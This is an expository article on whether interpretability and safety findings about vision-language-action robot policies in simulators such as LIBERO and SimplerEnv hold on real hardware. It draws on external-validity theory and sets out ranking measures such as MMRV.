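# Do interpretability and safety findings from simulated robot environments hold on real hardware?

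## Robot policies, simulators and the findings drawn from them

A robot policy is a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In classical robotics, engineers build that rule from explicit models of the arm's geometry, motors and control, and they can inspect it part by part. Newer policies are neural networks trained on recordings of people operating the robot. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes one such network that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. Nobody wrote down the rule that such a network follows, so researchers have to find out by experiment how it works and when it fails. They do much of this work in simulators, which are programs that compute the arm, the objects and the camera images. Simulation alone cannot show whether the results also hold for a physical arm.

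### Vision-language-action models

Most of the networks discussed here are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text, and train it further to imitate demonstrations. In the notation of Black and colleagues, this training maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), the log-probability that the network assigns to the demonstrated action a, given the observation o and the instruction ℓ. The action is often a chunk, a short run of consecutive movements that the network produces at once. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most of the underlying vision-language models have 2 to 4 billion parameters.

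One common design has a language model output robot movements as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. The usual example is OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its vision encoders turn patches of a single camera image into vectors, and a small projector maps those vectors into the input space of a language model, Llama 2. The language model then outputs seven tokens, each standing for one of the numbers that describe how the gripper should move. *OpenVLA* (2024) explains that the developers divided each number's range into 256 bins and reassigned the 256 least used tokens to represent them. They trained the model on 970,000 demonstrations from physical robots. A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, replaces the token output with a layer that produces continuous values (*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025).

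The other design, used in π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, combines a large vision-language part with a smaller "action expert" that has its own weights. The action expert generates movements by flow matching, which starts with random noise and corrects it in ten steps to produce an action chunk. At every layer, it draws on the activations of the vision-language part (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*). The action expert therefore gives π0.5 a second stream of activations to study. OpenVLA has only one, so a finding about the action expert has no direct counterpart there.

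A pretrained VLA often does poorly on a robot that was not in its training data. Fine-tuning adapts it through a further, much shorter round of training on demonstrations from the new setting. Fine-tuning experiments with OpenVLA used 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, and updating only 1.4% of the parameters worked about as well as updating all of them (68.2% against 69.7% success). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examined what fine-tuning changed inside π0-FAST, a relative of π0.5 that emits action tokens. The largest changes were almost all in how the network's internal vectors weighted action tokens, while their weighting of words changed only modestly.

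Researchers comparing simulation with hardware typically run one set of weights in the simulator, fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations, and another on the robot, fine-tuned on physical ones. Sometimes the model differs too. Häon and colleagues, for example, steered OpenVLA in simulation and π0-FAST on a physical arm. If the two results disagree, the cause may be the simulator or the difference in training.

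### The suites and their physical counterpart

LIBERO is the manipulation suite mentioned most often below. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. It contains 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. VLA researchers mostly don't use it to study lifelong learning. They fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and count successes on four sub-suites of ten tasks each.

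| Sub-suite | What differs from task to task |
|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate; only location tells them apart |
| LIBERO-Object | The object that the robot picks up and places |
| LIBERO-Goal | The goal; the objects and their layout stay fixed |
| LIBERO-Long | Objects, layouts and goals together, in longer tasks |

The remaining 90 tasks form LIBERO-90, which Liu and colleagues meant for pretraining.

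*Meta-World* (2019) introduced MetaWorld, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from reward rather than demonstrations. The set is meant especially for training one policy on many tasks, and all its tasks share one format for observations and actions. *Meta-World+* (2025) is a revised release that keeps the earlier task definitions so that researchers can reproduce old results.

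SimplerEnv (also SIMPLER) uses simulation to test policies trained on physical robots, the reverse of most simulation work. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built simulated versions of the two setups on which laboratories commonly test such policies, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusted the colours of the arm. They wanted a simulator realistic enough to show which policies are better, not an exact replica.

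All three suites are attractive partly because they allow large experiments. Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 rollouts across these suites and a fourth, ALOHA, which has two-armed tasks. By comparison, the main physical evaluation of OpenVLA on the WidowX arm used 170 rollouts per model. A simulator can also restore exactly the same starting position, so that two rollouts differ only in what the experimenter changed, and a policy can drive the gripper into the table without damaging any hardware.

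Another advantage of simulators is that they record the exact state of the scene. LIBERO decides success by checking statements such as In(A, B) against the simulator's record of where everything is, and the same record gives researchers the true value of any quantity they hope to find inside the network. On a real robot, somebody has to judge success by eye or build a sensor for it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that reward and stopping rules in simulation often use information that a physical setup cannot supply. Success rates in simulation and on hardware may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

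The usual physical counterpart is DROID, which is both a dataset and a robot platform. The dataset (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024, *DROID*) contains 76,000 demonstrations, about 350 hours, collected in 564 scenes with the help of 13 institutions. Every institution used the same equipment: a seven-joint Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper, two stereo cameras beside the table and one on the wrist, all on a movable desk. The arm received commands at 15 Hz. A laboratory that assembles this standard platform can therefore run VLA checkpoints that others have fine-tuned on the data. Grant and colleagues tabulate six earlier studies of VLA internals, of which three used DROID hardware, two used other arms and one used only simulation.

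### The reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between the simulated and the physical environment. They distinguish it from the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the expected return (roughly, how well the policy π performs). The size of one gap does not determine the size of the other. A robust policy may perform similarly in environments that differ considerably, while a policy trained in simulation may exploit an error in the simulator's physics and lose that advantage on the robot.

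The problem predates deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics, who evolved controllers by simulated selection, found that those that worked in the simulator could fail on the physical robot.

The survey treats the gap as a collection of many smaller ones. Five matter most for manipulation.

Rendered surfaces, lighting and backgrounds differ from photographed ones, and a policy can depend on details that a person would ignore. Li and colleagues found that Octo-Base, a policy trained on physical robots, never succeeded in their simulator with the robot arm's default colouring, but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one of their corrected colourings.

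To save computation, simulators model contact between objects as a set of points with simplified friction. Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction changes with speed. A mug held firmly between two simulated fingers can rotate or slip between real ones, so grasping is one of the less trustworthy parts of a simulated rollout.

Many simulators add random noise of constant size to their sensor measurements, whereas real sensor errors depend on the surface, the distance and the motion. A depth camera tends to lose readings along the edge of an object, where the gripper has to place its fingers. Most VLAs rely on ordinary colour cameras, which add lens flare and distortion from reading out the image line by line.

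A physical scene keeps moving while the network computes, so control delay can lower a robot's success rate. Compressing the OpenVLA model to 8-bit precision reduced its success rate from 71.3% to 58.1%. On the hardware used, this version produced only 1.2 actions a second, for a robot whose training data came from a 5 Hz controller. A 4-bit version that ran at 3 Hz succeeded 71.9% of the time. The two compressed versions predicted actions about equally well offline, so the OpenVLA paper attributes the drop to the delay. A simulator that pauses during the computation would not have revealed the problem.

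A VLA outputs a target, and a separate low-level controller moves the joints towards it with a set stiffness and damping. When Li and colleagues copied these settings from the real Google Robot into the simulator and replayed a recorded demonstration, the simulated arm strayed from the recorded path and missed the drink can it was meant to pick up. After they tuned the settings to match recorded motion, the same commands produced a successful grasp.

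### Reading and changing activations

Success rates measure how often a policy completes its task. To learn how the policy produces its actions, researchers work with its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer. Four methods borrowed from language-model research recur in the cases below.

A **linear probe** tests whether a policy's activations encode a quantity linearly. The researcher records activations x together with the true value of the quantity, such as the gripper's height, and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wᵀx + b predicts that value. The researcher then tests the probe on data not used in the fit. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, stress that accurate prediction does not show that the representation can be used to change behaviour. The activations may contain information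 that the policy does not act on.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is used to find quantities in a network that nobody specified beforehand. A network seems to represent more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of several. The SAE is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large learned set. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective, which is a penalty for poor reconstruction plus λ times the total feature activity. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Traditionally, a person names each feature after training by inspecting the moments when it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Ahmed and colleagues instead choose names by a fixed rule and test them on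 new episodes. For a policy with an action expert, they fit a separate SAE to each stream.

**Steering** changes activations while the robot is running, to see whether behaviour changes with them. In its simplest form the researcher adds a direction w, taken from a probe or an SAE feature, to the activation:

x ← x + αw

The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention. If w came from a probe for upward motion, a positive α should make the arm move higher. Häon and colleagues instead hold a chosen group of neurons at a fixed value. Random directions or neurons are a useful control for both methods, because any large enough disturbance will change what the arm does.

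In **activation injection**, Grant and colleagues record a policy's activations during a successful rollout of task A. They then start a rollout of task B and, at every time step, replace all activations at chosen layers with those from the same step of A. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the arm carries out A's movements in B's scene, the injected activations were enough to determine the movement. The method requires a recording but no fitted direction or second network.

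### Policy, fitted tool and claim

"Does it transfer to the real robot?" can be a question about a policy, a fitted tool or a claim. For a policy, the question is whether a network trained in simulation still does its task on hardware. Most sim-to-real research tries to answer this, and the performance gap also concerns this question. A fitted tool is something like a probe, a steering direction or a failure detector that a researcher fitted to simulated rollouts and would like to use on a robot without refitting. A claim might be that moving an object by a few centimetres makes the policy fail.

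Whether a policy transfers from simulation to hardware is a separate question from whether a finding about it does. SimplerEnv uses no policies trained in simulation, but a weakness found there may or may not appear when the same policy runs on its robot. A policy could also succeed equally often in simulation and on hardware but fail for different reasons in each.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steered π0.5 in LIBERO and on DROID hardware, but for the hardware tasks they fitted new probes to physical rollouts. Their experiment therefore tests the general claim that a VLA can be steered along directions found by a linear probe, but not whether a probe fitted in LIBERO would have worked on the robot. That probe could well have failed there because the weights and images were different, even if the general claim is true.

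The question is whether a claim holds on real hardware, so fitted tools such as probes and detectors matter only when the claim relies on them. How much they matter depends on the claim's wording. "Gripper position is linearly readable from the activations" can be tested with a new probe in each setting, if someone can supply the labels. "This detector will warn of failures on the robot" refers to one set of weights and one alarm threshold, so refitting the detector on physical data would test a different claim.

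## What external validity theory asks of a finding

Suppose a researcher finds in LIBERO that dimming the lights makes a policy drop more objects. To apply that result to a real arm, the researcher has to assume something about how the simulator differs from the arm's surroundings. Social scientists and doctors face the same problem when they apply a result from one school, hospital or country to another. Their work, and that of philosophers of science, shows that different findings need quite different assumptions.

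### Internal and external validity

The standard vocabulary comes from education research. Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*. Internal validity is about whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and external validity is about the "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" to which the effect generalises. They called internal validity the basic minimum because nobody can interpret an experiment without it. They thought the question of external validity, like the general problem of induction, can never be completely settled.

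They also warned that a feature that strengthens one kind of validity can weaken another. Simulated robot experiments are an extreme case. A simulator can repeat a starting position exactly, but it does so by holding fixed, or leaving out, much of what varies around a real arm.

Physical trials tend to have weaker internal validity than simulated ones. Daylight changes during an afternoon of testing, and the person judging success may grow stricter. Campbell and Stanley classed such changes as "history" and "instrumentation", two threats to internal validity. So when a simulated and a physical result disagree, the physical one is not automatically right.

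*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that neither randomised experiments nor observational studies can guarantee external validity, and traces most concerns about it to effects that differ from case to case. If dimming the lights raised a robot's drop rate equally for every policy, object and table, it would not matter which ones the researcher had tested.

### Units, treatments, outcomes and contexts

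According to Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), external validity depends on how well a cause-and-effect finding holds when the persons, settings, treatments or outcomes change. The same four dimensions describe a robot experiment if "persons" is replaced with "units" and "settings" with "contexts".

The units are rollouts, each with a particular policy and arrangement of objects. A researcher who tested one OpenVLA checkpoint on ten tasks has to ask whether other checkpoints, objects and starting positions would give the same result.

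The treatment is whatever the experimenter changes on purpose. Dimming the lights in a simulator may mean lowering one number in the renderer, but turning down a real lamp also alters the shadows and may make the camera lengthen its exposure, which blurs moving objects. The simulated treatment therefore matches only part of the physical one. Steering is easier to reproduce because adding αw to an activation is the same arithmetic in both places, but a value of α that works for activations from rendered images may be too small or too large for activations from photographs.

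The simulated and hardware experiments can measure different outcomes. For example, LIBERO checks success automatically, while a person may judge it on the real robot. A researcher may also care about an outcome that the simulated experiment did not measure, such as damage to the object.

The context is everything that stays the same throughout an experiment, such as the contact model and the controller settings. Whether a difference belongs to the units or the context depends on what the experimenter varied. If lighting varied across the simulated rollouts, the data show how the drop rate depends on it. If friction had a single value throughout, the researcher needs another source to learn how friction affects the drop rate.

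How much of the finding the researcher wants to carry over also matters. Shadish and colleagues distinguish between whether an effect's size stays constant and whether its direction does. A warehouse manager deciding whether to buy better lamps needs the size, to weigh the cost of the lamps against the number of drops they would prevent. A researcher testing the theory that the policy relies on fine visual detail may need only the direction, because the theory predicts more drops in dim light but not how many more.

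Generalising the sign of an effect takes weaker assumptions than generalising its size. A researcher can repeat the experiment under varied conditions, such as different policies, renderers and friction values. If dimming raises the drop rate in every condition, and the effect on the real robot lies within the range of the simulated effects, then dimming must also raise the real robot's drop rate, wherever in that range the effect lies.

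The weak point is the assumption that the real effect falls within that range. If every simulator in the set pauses while the network computes, adding another that pauses does not help the range cover the effect on a robot that keeps moving in the meantime, so twenty simulated variants may be little better than two.

### Reweighting a result for a new setting

Generalising the size of an effect requires a calculation. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) works out when researchers can apply an experimental result to a setting where they can only observe. Most of the earlier literature listed "threats", or things that could go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim complained that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They wanted "licensing assumptions", conditions that would justify the transfer if they held.

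Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment for each age group. The population of New York is older, so the average effect there may differ. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, the result for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x instead of observing it. The age group is z, and the asterisk marks quantities for New York. The formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

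The same formula works for a robot. Suppose that a policy drops objects in 5% of bright scenes and 40% of dim ones, and that 80% of the scenes in the simulator are bright. The simulated drop rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%

In a warehouse where only 30% of scenes are bright, the formula gives

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%

A person with a light meter can measure how many warehouse scenes are bright without running the policy there.

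The prediction depends on each lighting condition having the same drop rate in simulation and in the warehouse. Suppose the simulated objects are less slippery than the real ones, and the real rates are 10% in bright scenes and 60% in dim ones. The warehouse then has a drop rate of 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 60% = 45%. Reweighting the simulated results could not have produced that number, because any weighted average of the simulated rates, 5% and 40%, is at most 40%.

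Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in selection diagrams, which have arrows from causes to effects and a marker, S, pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. In the warehouse example, S points at lighting. Leaving out an arrow from S to drops means assuming that the drop rate within each lighting condition is the same in both settings. If the simulated friction is wrong, the diagram needs that arrow, and the formula no longer applies.

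The researcher may be able to repair the calculation by also varying friction, measuring the drop rate for every combination of lighting and friction, and weighting each combination by its frequency in the warehouse. This requires friction measurements from the warehouse and a simulator whose contact model is right at each friction value. If real packaging deforms in the gripper and simulated packaging does not, there may be no friction setting that gives the right drop rate.

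Reweighting can also fail because z is the wrong variable. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim replace age with language skill, which has no effect on the outcome but correlates with age. People with the same skill may differ in age between the two cities, so the effect at a given skill level may differ too. A robotics researcher would make this mistake by recording the hour instead of the lighting. Evening scenes might be dim in the simulator but bright in a warehouse that keeps its lamps on, and reweighting by hour would then predict too many drops.

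The variable z also cannot be something the policy influences, such as how firmly the gripper closes. If it were, the researcher would need to know how often each grip occurs when this policy runs in the warehouse, because frequencies from other policies would give the wrong weights.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, sorts the differences between two settings into three levels. The settings may differ in the distribution of some condition W, in the parameters that govern how much W matters, or in the structure of the mechanism. In a simple version of Khosrowi's equations, the outcome is

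Y = c + βX + γWX + v

where X is the treatment and v collects all other influences. A one-unit change in X changes Y by β + γW. Reweighting corrects for a different average W, but it goes wrong if γ is different.

The warehouse example has differences at the first two levels. The share of dim scenes is a difference in distribution. Dim light causes a drop of 50 percentage points with the slippery objects instead of 35, which is a difference in parameters. Differences in parameters can even reverse an effect. In Khosrowi's example, supplementary teaching may help pupils in one school but hurt them in another where classmates stigmatise those who attend. Control delay would be a difference in structure if slow computation cannot affect the grasp in the simulator.

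### Support factors

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2011) argues that a good trial supports only the claim "it works somewhere", whereas a decision-maker needs to know "it will work for us". On this view, a treatment's success under the ideal conditions of a randomised trial is no better a basis for generalising than its success with any other individuals in any other circumstances.

Causes rarely act alone. Rol and Cartwright (2012), in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, argue that an intervention needs helping factors (also called support factors), and that each study is likely to have its own local mix of them. They therefore do not expect external validity to be very common. Cartwright and Hardie, whose book is the subject of *Causal inference and random trials* (2013), add that causal principles themselves vary from place to place. Anyone who wants to repeat a success elsewhere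 has to know that the same factor can play a causal role there.

Cartwright's best-known example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It gave mothers and young children extra food, health care and advice, and independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) note in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* that the children's biology was probably much the same in the two places, but the households were different. Families in Bangladesh often used the extra food in place of ordinary meals and gave it to other family members. The programme also taught mothers, but men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law was in charge.

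Support factors are easy to overlook in a simulator because they are often present by default. Adding an "upward" direction to a policy's activations raises the arm only if the low-level controller follows the network's targets, the motors can lift the load and nothing is in the way. Li and colleagues' simulated arm missed the drink can until they retuned the controller, which shows how much a result can depend on one such factor.

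Rol and Cartwright argue that findings also fail to carry over because researchers describe the cause too concretely. In Tamil Nadu the cause may have been "teaching the mother", but "teaching whoever controls the food" could have held in both places. A claim about one numbered feature of one sparse autoencoder has the same problem, because a network with other weights may not have that feature. The claim that a linear direction for gripper height exists, and that changing it moves the arm, is more likely to carry over. But it is less useful to an engineer, who still has to find the direction in the new network.

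### The extrapolator's circle

All of these approaches require knowledge of the target setting. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries*, calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying a result to the target, a researcher has to know that the two settings are alike in the ways that matter. But learning this seems to require knowing how the cause works in the target, and a researcher who knows that no longer needs the original study.

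One way around this is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this would make extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers know least.

The circle takes a simple form for robots. The surest way to find out whether a simulated drop rate holds on a physical arm is to run the policy on the arm and count the drops, but that makes the simulation unnecessary. The problem is milder than in toxicology, where researchers cannot ethically run the experiment on people. A laboratory can run some physical rollouts, but they are slow, so researchers need to find a small set of physical measurements that would justify relying on a much larger set of simulated ones.

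*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, proposes Steel's comparative process tracing as a way to extrapolate from a model to a target despite relevant differences between them and limited information about the target. The researcher first works out the mechanism in the model step by step, then compares the model and target only at the stages where they are most likely to differ in ways that matter. Ideally, these stages include a bottleneck near the end of the mechanism, through which any effect has to pass.

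Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. According to Trott, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but only mice detoxified the poison very effectively in the second. Products of the poison also bound to DNA in rat liver cells, and a characteristic mutation appeared both in rats and in human cells grown in a dish. Rats were therefore a better model for humans than mice were.

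Khosrowi illustrates the logic with a causal chain that runs from exposure C, through several stages, to a bottleneck E and then cancer Y. If changing C still changes E in the target, then any differences in the stages between them did not block the effect, and the researcher does not have to find those differences. This shows that C affects Y in both places, but not that the effect is equally large.

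### Tracing a process through a network

A robot policy also has a chain like this. Camera images produce activations, activations produce movement commands, the commands move the joints, and the joints bring the gripper into contact with an object. The commands are a bottleneck, because the network can affect the world only through them. If dimming real images changes the commands as it did in simulation, differences in how the network processed the images matter less. This comparison does not cover friction, because friction comes after the commands in the chain.

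A claim about a mechanism needs a comparison inside the network. The network's design determines its bottlenecks, the points that all information must pass through. In a single-stream model such as OpenVLA, everything passes through the full set of activations at each layer. In π0.5, the action expert draws on the vision-language part at every layer, so information can bypass any single layer of that part.

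The comparison also has to show that the policy uses a quantity, because a probe may find information that the policy doesn't act on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing this by removing or changing the information and checking that later activations or behaviour change as expected.

Even a successful intervention does not by itself show what the changed component does. In an example Hu and colleagues give, silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so the immediate effect did not reveal the region's own function. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what an intervention should change and what it should leave alone. If a direction represents gripper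 height, adding it should raise the gripper without changing its sideways path or opening its fingers. Comparative process tracing would require that pattern to appear on the robot as well as in the simulator.

There is a further complication when the simulated and physical experiments use different weights. The researcher then has to decide what counts as the same mechanism in two networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two networks can correspond:

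- They perform the same function.
- They emerge at a similar point in training.
- They occupy similar positions.
- They interact with other parts in similar ways.
- They have a similar geometry in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on small language models of four sizes, with nine random seeds for each size. Attention heads are components that draw information from other positions in a text, and the test covered those that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every model, but their positions within the model varied considerably, especially between sizes.

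Those networks started from different random weights. Two fine-tuned copies of one VLA share a parent, so they may correspond more closely, though Trott's results do not show how closely. The results are still a reason not to assume that a layer or feature number means the same thing in both copies. If the simulator and the robot use identical weights, this problem disappears and only the inputs differ.

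### Is knowledge of mechanisms complete enough?

Howick and colleagues doubt that mechanisms can usually justify extrapolation, mainly because researchers tend to know only part of them. Doctors once reasoned, plausibly, that certain drugs would prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack by reducing extra heartbeats. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those on two of the drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had also activated a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected.

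Choosing a bottleneck does not remove this difficulty, because the researcher still has to know that no other route leads to the outcome. A steering direction found by a probe is one among thousands, and adding it may affect the arm in ways the probe was never meant to detect. Howick and colleagues also point out that knowledge of a mechanism often comes from tightly controlled laboratory conditions and may not hold elsewhere. A mechanism found in LIBERO may fail to hold outside it for the same reason.

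Khosrowi also objects that policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has yet tried in the target, so there is no process there to trace. In the aflatoxin case there was one, because people had already been exposed and fallen ill. But if no one has handed out bed nets in a region, data from that region cannot show whether people would hang them over their beds or fish with them.

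Robot researchers can partly test whether a simulation finding holds on real hardware without moving an arm. They can feed recorded images from a physical dataset such as DROID into the network and compare its activations and commands with those from simulation. This resembles the tests on human cells in a dish. It omits feedback, since the recorded images do not change in response to the network's commands.

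Researchers can record and change every activation in a network, but biologists can't do the equivalent with a liver. Incomplete understanding is therefore a weaker objection to relying on mechanisms here than in medicine, though it still applies to the physical part of the causal chain. Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation. For a robot policy, it seems reasonable to use that knowledge to decide which physical trials to run, but to be much more cautious about using it to replace the trials.

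### Experiments that show what can happen

Some experiments do not need to resemble the real world. *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, argues that critics often fault laboratory studies for failing to support a generalisation that nobody intended. An experiment may instead test whether a theory correctly predicts what will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. Artificial conditions can even strengthen a result, for instance when an effect appears in a setting that should have made it unlikely.

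This defence applies to much interpretability research. If changing a few activations makes a simulated arm move faster, then the network can respond in this way, even though the kitchen is artificial, because the rendered images were real inputs to it. But Mook's argument defends only this claim about the network. The experiment does not show that photographs would put the network into a similar state, or that a physical arm would follow the faster commands.

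### Six kinds of claim

How much has to match between simulator and robot depends on what the researcher is claiming. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Claim | Example | What it needs in order to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The policy can ignore its instruction | At least one real situation that triggers the behaviour |
| Direction | Dim light increases drops | The same sign on the robot, with the support factors in place |
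| Ranking | Policy A succeeds more often than policy B | Simulator errors too small or too similar across policies to reverse the order |
| Magnitude | The policy drops 12% of objects | The right rate within each condition and the right mix of conditions |
| Mechanism | The policy uses a certain direction to control height | The same computation in use on physical inputs, as interventions show |
| Absence | The policy never hits the shelf | Tests that include every real condition that could cause the failure |

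The easiest claim to confirm is that a behaviour exists, because a single physical rollout that shows it is enough. Failing to see the behaviour in a few rollouts proves little, since it may be rare.

The direction of an effect can hold on real hardware despite large errors in the simulator, provided that nothing reverses the effect. It can only be observed, however, if the robot's performance has room to change. If the policy already drops every object on the real robot in good light, dimming the lights cannot make it drop more, so that result would not be evidence against the simulated finding.

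A simulator can rank policies correctly even when it gets every success rate wrong. If policy A succeeds in 70% of simulated rollouts and policy B in 60%, and each loses 30 percentage points on hardware, A still succeeds more often. If A loses 30 points and B only 10, the order reverses. The ranking can change when the simulator's errors favour one policy, for example because that policy relies on a visual detail that the renderer happens to get right.

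The magnitude of an effect is harder to transfer, because an error at any of Khosrowi's three levels can change the number. The accuracy needed depends on the decision. An error of five percentage points may not matter for a policy that drops 40% of objects, but it matters a great deal for one that is supposed to drop 1%.

Matching behaviour in simulation and on hardware does not establish that the mechanism is the same, because two different computations can produce the same movement. The same computation may also operate in both settings while success rates differ, perhaps because the real gripper slips. A claim about mechanism can therefore hold on hardware when a claim about magnitude fails.

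The hardest finding to transfer from simulation to hardware is that a behavior never occurs. If a policy completes 1,000 independent simulated rollouts without hitting the shelf, the researcher can be 95% confident that its collision rate in those simulated conditions is below about 0.3%. But if real collisions come from control delay, and the simulator pauses while the network computes, none of those rollouts tested for them. Running a million more in the same simulator would not fix this, and a single collision on the physical arm would refute the claim that the policy never hits the shelf.

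## Do simulated scores rank robot policies correctly?

A laboratory with six candidate policies usually wants to know which one to keep, and a simulator can test all six overnight. The simulated success rates don't have to be accurate for this, as long as they put the policies in the right order. Roboticists have checked simulated rankings on hardware more often than most other simulated findings, partly because the check doesn't require access to the networks' internals. They run the policies in simulation and on real robots, then compare the success rates.

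When Li and colleagues introduced SIMPLER in 2024, they made the first systematic check of whether simulated scores correctly rank manipulation policies trained on physical robots. The policies they tested are now old, but researchers still use their measures and have repeated the test with newer policies.

### How SIMPLER matched its two robots

Li and colleagues tuned the simulated controllers by replaying demonstrations from public datasets. They searched for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized the sum of the gripper's average position and rotation errors.

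They made the backgrounds from the first frame of a real evaluation video, erasing the robot and the loose objects. They projected photographed textures onto objects that looked too different from the real ones. Because the Google Robot's arm can change colour on camera as it moves, they averaged its results over four colourings. They put much less effort into the physics, giving each object a uniform density and a friction value typical of its material.

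The comparison on the Google Robot covered six policies. Three were checkpoints of RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. The others were RT-1-X, a version trained on data from many robots, the larger RT-2-X, and Octo-Base. The tasks were picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, opening and closing drawers, and putting an apple in a drawer. The protocol called for 216 physical trials per policy. The comparison on the WidowX arm covered three policies on four other tasks, with 24 trials per policy on each task. Each policy used the same weights in simulation and on the real robot, without any training on simulated images.

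### Two measures of agreement

Suppose that N policies have real success rates R₁ to R_N and simulated success rates S₁ to S_N, with averages R̄ and S̄. The Pearson correlation across policies is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and about 0 when there is no linear relationship.

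Li and colleagues saw two weaknesses in Pearson's r. If simulated and real scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, r is lower even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly. And when the policies perform almost equally well on the robot, r depends mostly on noise in the trials. Spearman's correlation avoids the first problem because it uses only the ranks, but swapping two nearly equal policies lowers it as much as swapping a good one with a bad one.

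They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1[the simulator misorders i and j]

The last factor is 1 if the simulator misorders the pair and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real performance gap among its misordered pairs. It then averages these gaps over all policies, so a perfect ranking gives 0.

Here is an invented example with three policies and two simulators:

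| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 | | |
| Simulator 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.033 |
| Simulator 2 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.54 | 0.233 |

The real rates average 0.65, so they differ from their mean by 0.15, −0.05 and −0.10. Simulator 1's scores differ from their own mean by 0.117, −0.083 and −0.033. The products of these paired deviations add up to 0.025, and dividing that sum by √(0.035 × 0.0217) gives r = 0.91. For simulator 2, the products add up to −0.015, which gives r = −0.54.

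Simulator 1 misorders only B and C, whose real rates differ by 0.05, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.033. Simulator 2 ranks A, the best policy, last. The largest difference in real rate between each policy and one it is misordered with is 0.25 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.25 for C, so the MMRV is 0.70/3 = 0.233. A laboratory that relied on simulator 1 would pick A, while one that relied on simulator 2 would pick B, whose real rate is 20 percentage points lower.

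The worst possible MMRV for these three policies is 0.233, because MMRV cannot exceed the gaps between their real rates. If the real rates lay within five points of each other, even a completely reversed ranking would score at most 0.05. A low MMRV is therefore weak evidence of correct ranking unless the policies differ substantially on the robot. Neither measure changes if every simulated score drops by 30 points.

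### What SIMPLER's correlations rest on

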